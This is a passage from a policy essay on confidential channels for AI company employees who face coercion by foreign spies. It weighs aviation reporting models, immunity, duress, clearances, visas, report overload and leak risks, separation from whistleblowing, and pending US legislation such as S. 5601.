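The aviation rules' exclusions for deliberate acts and crimes would leave out the AI employees who most need protection. Someone who hands over a trade secret under threat does so deliberately and may be committing a crime, and NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department with the name still attached. The aviation rules are therefore a good model for accidental disclosures, such as an engineer saying too much at dinner, but not for coerced ones, such as an engineer copying files to save a parent.

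Removing names from reports works less well at an AI company. Investigators can't protect an employee's father without knowing who the employee is, and a report without a name can still identify someone if only three people install updates on a particular military network. An independent body could instead combine several reports before warning other companies about a tactic, which would make it harder to tell who was targeted.

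Airlines and other employers run their own reporting programmes alongside NASA's. According to Air Facts Journal, more than 500 organisations have agreements with the FAA to run such programmes, and they can send copies of internal reports to NASA. So several reporting routes can coexist without making people report twice. Conklin notes that the employers' programmes do not offer blanket immunity either.

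NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, and the FAA says that confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management. AOPA observes that pilots often file to qualify for the waiver of punishment, which suggests that the protection brings in reports. Flying has become much safer since 1975, but it is hard to measure how much the reporting system contributed, because aircraft, training and radar also improved and no comparable country went without such a system.

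The FAA has also changed its terms for pilots. It complained that the original immunity made its rules hard to enforce, and in 1979 it narrowed that immunity over strong objections. The ban on using reports in enforcement is a binding regulation, but the waiver of punishment appears in non-binding guidance. AI company employees would be safer if a statute, or at least a signed agreement, protected them.

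### What would persuade people to report

The choice model described earlier suggests that people will report only if both their families and their careers are protected. To protect careers, a company could promise not to discipline anyone who promptly reports an odd contact, even if they said too much. It could also promise not to dismiss or sue an employee who gave in to a threat, provided they reported it within 72 hours, told the truth and handed over nothing more. These promises would not cover an employee who took money or planned a theft.

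Prosecutors can grant immunity from prosecution, but a company cannot. In April 2024 the Justice Department's Criminal Division began offering non-prosecution agreements to some people who disclosed their own part in certain corporate crimes. That programme was not designed for espionage, but a similar one could cover coerced employees. Until one exists, an employee who has handed something over should have a lawyer seek a written agreement with prosecutors before describing what happened.

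Some coerced employees could also argue duress, a defence that generally requires an immediate threat of death or serious injury and no reasonable way to escape it. In 1984 a federal appeals court ruled that a jury should hear this defence from Juan Manuel Contento-Pachon, a Colombian taxi driver who had smuggled cocaine. He said traffickers had threatened to kill his wife and child, and that he had not gone to the Colombian police because he believed the traffickers paid them. Companies should explain to staff that knowing about a trusted reporting line and not using it could weaken this defence.

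Staff also need to know that they will not automatically lose their clearance for reporting a threat. At present, a company may have to report the debt or affair behind a threat as adverse information. The government could change its rules so that being a victim of coercion never counts as adverse in itself. It could still act if the review found that the employee had sold secrets.

Foreign employees may worry more about their visas. Pausing someone's access on full pay lets them keep the job their visa depends on, while an unpaid suspension could break the wage rules for H-1B workers. Government officials should also promise not to use threat reports for immigration enforcement, because foreign staff who remember the Commerce Department's June letter may otherwise fear that reporting a threat will lead to new restrictions. Federal law already restricts how officials share information about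 crime victims who apply for U visas.

No one can guarantee complete secrecy. If the attacker goes on trial, the defence will have a right to see much of the evidence, and the employee may have to testify. It is better to explain this on the first call than to promise confidentiality and break the promise later.

### Too many reports, leaks and political misuse

A channel that accepts reports of every odd contact will receive many about harmless ones. Suppose 20,000 AI employees each file one report every two years. That makes 10,000 reports a year, or 40 per working day. If each takes 15 minutes to read and one in 20 needs a full day's work, about four full-time people could handle them. Urgent calls would need a separate team, so that emergencies such as kidnappings don't wait behind routine reports.

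Penalties for failing to report can make the overload much worse. American financial institutions can be fined for missing a suspicious transaction, and they filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4 per cent of reports. The institute had a reason to publicise a low figure, because banks want fewer duties, and a report can be useful even if nobody contacts the bank. Even so, an AI company that feared a fine for every missed contact would probably report everything to the FBI.

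Insiders can also leak a central file, as happened with the Treasury's file of bank reports. Natalie Edwards, a senior official at the bureau that keeps it, gave confidential reports to a journalist and received a six-month prison sentence in 2021. A file of AI staff under threat would be more dangerous, because it would list people a spy could pressure and the best way to pressure them. The independent body should therefore store accounts of the approaches separately from names, and delete the names once a case closes unless a court needs them. Deleting names would make it harder to notice a second approach to the same person years later, but the employee can keep the receipt and mention the first case.

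Staff may also fear their own government, especially if reports go to an agency that is in a dispute with their company. Anthropic, for example, spent much of 2026 fighting the Pentagon in court. A law could limit the use of threat reports to protecting people and catching attackers, require a court order for any other use, and have an inspector general check who had searched the reports. Involving the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, as Frazier suggests, offers less reassurance than it once did, because President Trump removed three of its members in January 2025, leaving too few to make formal decisions.

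### Keeping threat reports apart from whistleblowing

The security team that handles threat reports should not also handle whistleblower reports. A threat report concerns someone targeting the company's staff, but a whistleblower accuses the company itself of doing something dangerous or illegal, and the security team works for the people being accused.

Corporate security teams have abused their position before. In 2019 members of eBay's security staff harassed a Massachusetts couple whose newsletter criticised the company, sending them live cockroaches and a bloody pig mask. The team's former head was sentenced to nearly five years in prison. An AI company could abuse its position less crudely, for example by asking staff to report colleagues who meet journalists and claiming that it was looking for spies. Such a request would clearly breach the protocol, because journalists are on the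 list of contacts that staff never have to report.

Some complaints belong in both categories. When the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that China could infiltrate OpenAI, he was describing a foreign threat and criticising his employer's security. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He called the dismissal politically motivated, while OpenAI said his concerns did not lead to it. In such a case, the independent body could send the details of a suspected spy to the FBI and the complaint about weak security to a regulator. The employee would have a dated receipt to show if the company later punished them.

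The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who report security failures that could let foreigners acquire AI technology. It would cover an employee who complained about unlocked doors, but it offers no help to one whose father is in danger. Whistleblowers inside the intelligence agencies have a separate route to Congress. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a proposal to give them security guidance within seven days.

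### Should reporting be compulsory?

A company may keep quiet about a compromised employee because the news could frighten customers and investors, or because it would rather dismiss the person without involving the FBI. Voluntary reporting would therefore miss some of the worst cases and leave other companies unaware that the same attacker might approach them next.

But legally requiring frightened employees to report could backfire, because anyone who had already missed the deadline would have a reason never to come forward. A sensible compromise is to require companies, but not employees, to report threats and handovers that involve model weights or government systems. Reporting odd contacts could stay voluntary for both.

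The closest bill to this is the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, or S. 5601, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 29 September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would cover companies that have or are seeking Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, and that have either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. They would have to report incidents such as espionage, theft and sabotage, and renew their security declarations at least every 90 days.

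S. 5601 would also give companies 72 hours to report anything that presents an acute national security risk, which might include the threat to Elena's father. The Pentagon would then have seven days to inform two congressional committees, so more people would learn about an ongoing case. The Vanguard USA does not mention any protection for the employee involved.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), proposed in June by Ronny Jackson of Texas, is a voluntary alternative. It would have the Pentagon publish guidance on vetting, access controls and monitoring for its AI contractors, but they would not have to adopt it. The amendment does not create a reporting channel. Better guidance could prevent some cases, but it would not give the Pentagon a way to learn of those that still occurred.

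IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* reported that on 7 October Banks asked the Pentagon to find out what leading AI companies already do against spies and where the gaps are. He cited the former Google engineer's conviction for economic espionage, which the judge had thrown out in August. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, he described a reporting duty for government AI contractors as part of the annual defence bill. The bill's final text was still not public in early December, when Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* described the negotiations, so it was unclear whether the duty had survived.

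### The NSA playbook and other proposals

Congress has already considered a broader AI security plan. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" on protecting the most capable models from theft. The Senate version would require interviews with experts, visits to facilities and two reports to Congress, each with a public version (ExecutiveGov, *Senators Introduce AI Security Readiness Act*, November 2025). The Senate text includes insider threats in its definition of technology theft.

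A narrower provision, reproduced in full in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), became law the next month. It requires the NSA to publish guidance on defending AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, with a focus on cybersecurity. It does not mention insiders, threats to staff or reporting. Another part of the same defence law requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework that covers insider threats and includes procedures for reporting incidents, according to Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organisation. A framework for contractors could include threats to employees, but Apollo's summary does not mention any requirement to include them.

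The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would create a three-year pilot programme in which the NSA shares warnings with AI companies that serve the military or intelligence agencies. Information the companies send back would be exempt from public disclosure, and their trade secrets would stay protected. The NSA could not exclude a company because of its political views or those of its staff. These provisions help address distrust, but they mainly protect companies. The bill limits how companies may use the government's intelligence but sets no equivalent limit on how the government may use an employee's report.

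The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a bill to examine shortfalls in the counterintelligence information that people have to report. That review could cover AI staff without security clearances. The White House could also act without Congress by giving the FBI a role in protecting AI research, similar to the one that Defense One says it already has for quantum research.

Bills about AI incidents mostly concern models rather than people. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous model behaviour or stolen weights, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Companies could send a short first report and add details later, which would also suit threats to staff. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act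 of 2026* also aims to improve the tracking of security and safety incidents.

A proposal from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, described by Capitol Releases, would protect AI companies from antitrust claims when they share information about foreign adversaries and other dangers. This could let rival companies warn each other about a fake recruiter who is targeting them both.

Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with new Democratic majorities. Companies can set up a phone line, a paid pause and an FBI contact without waiting for legislation, but only the government can provide protection from prosecution and safeguards for clearances and visas.
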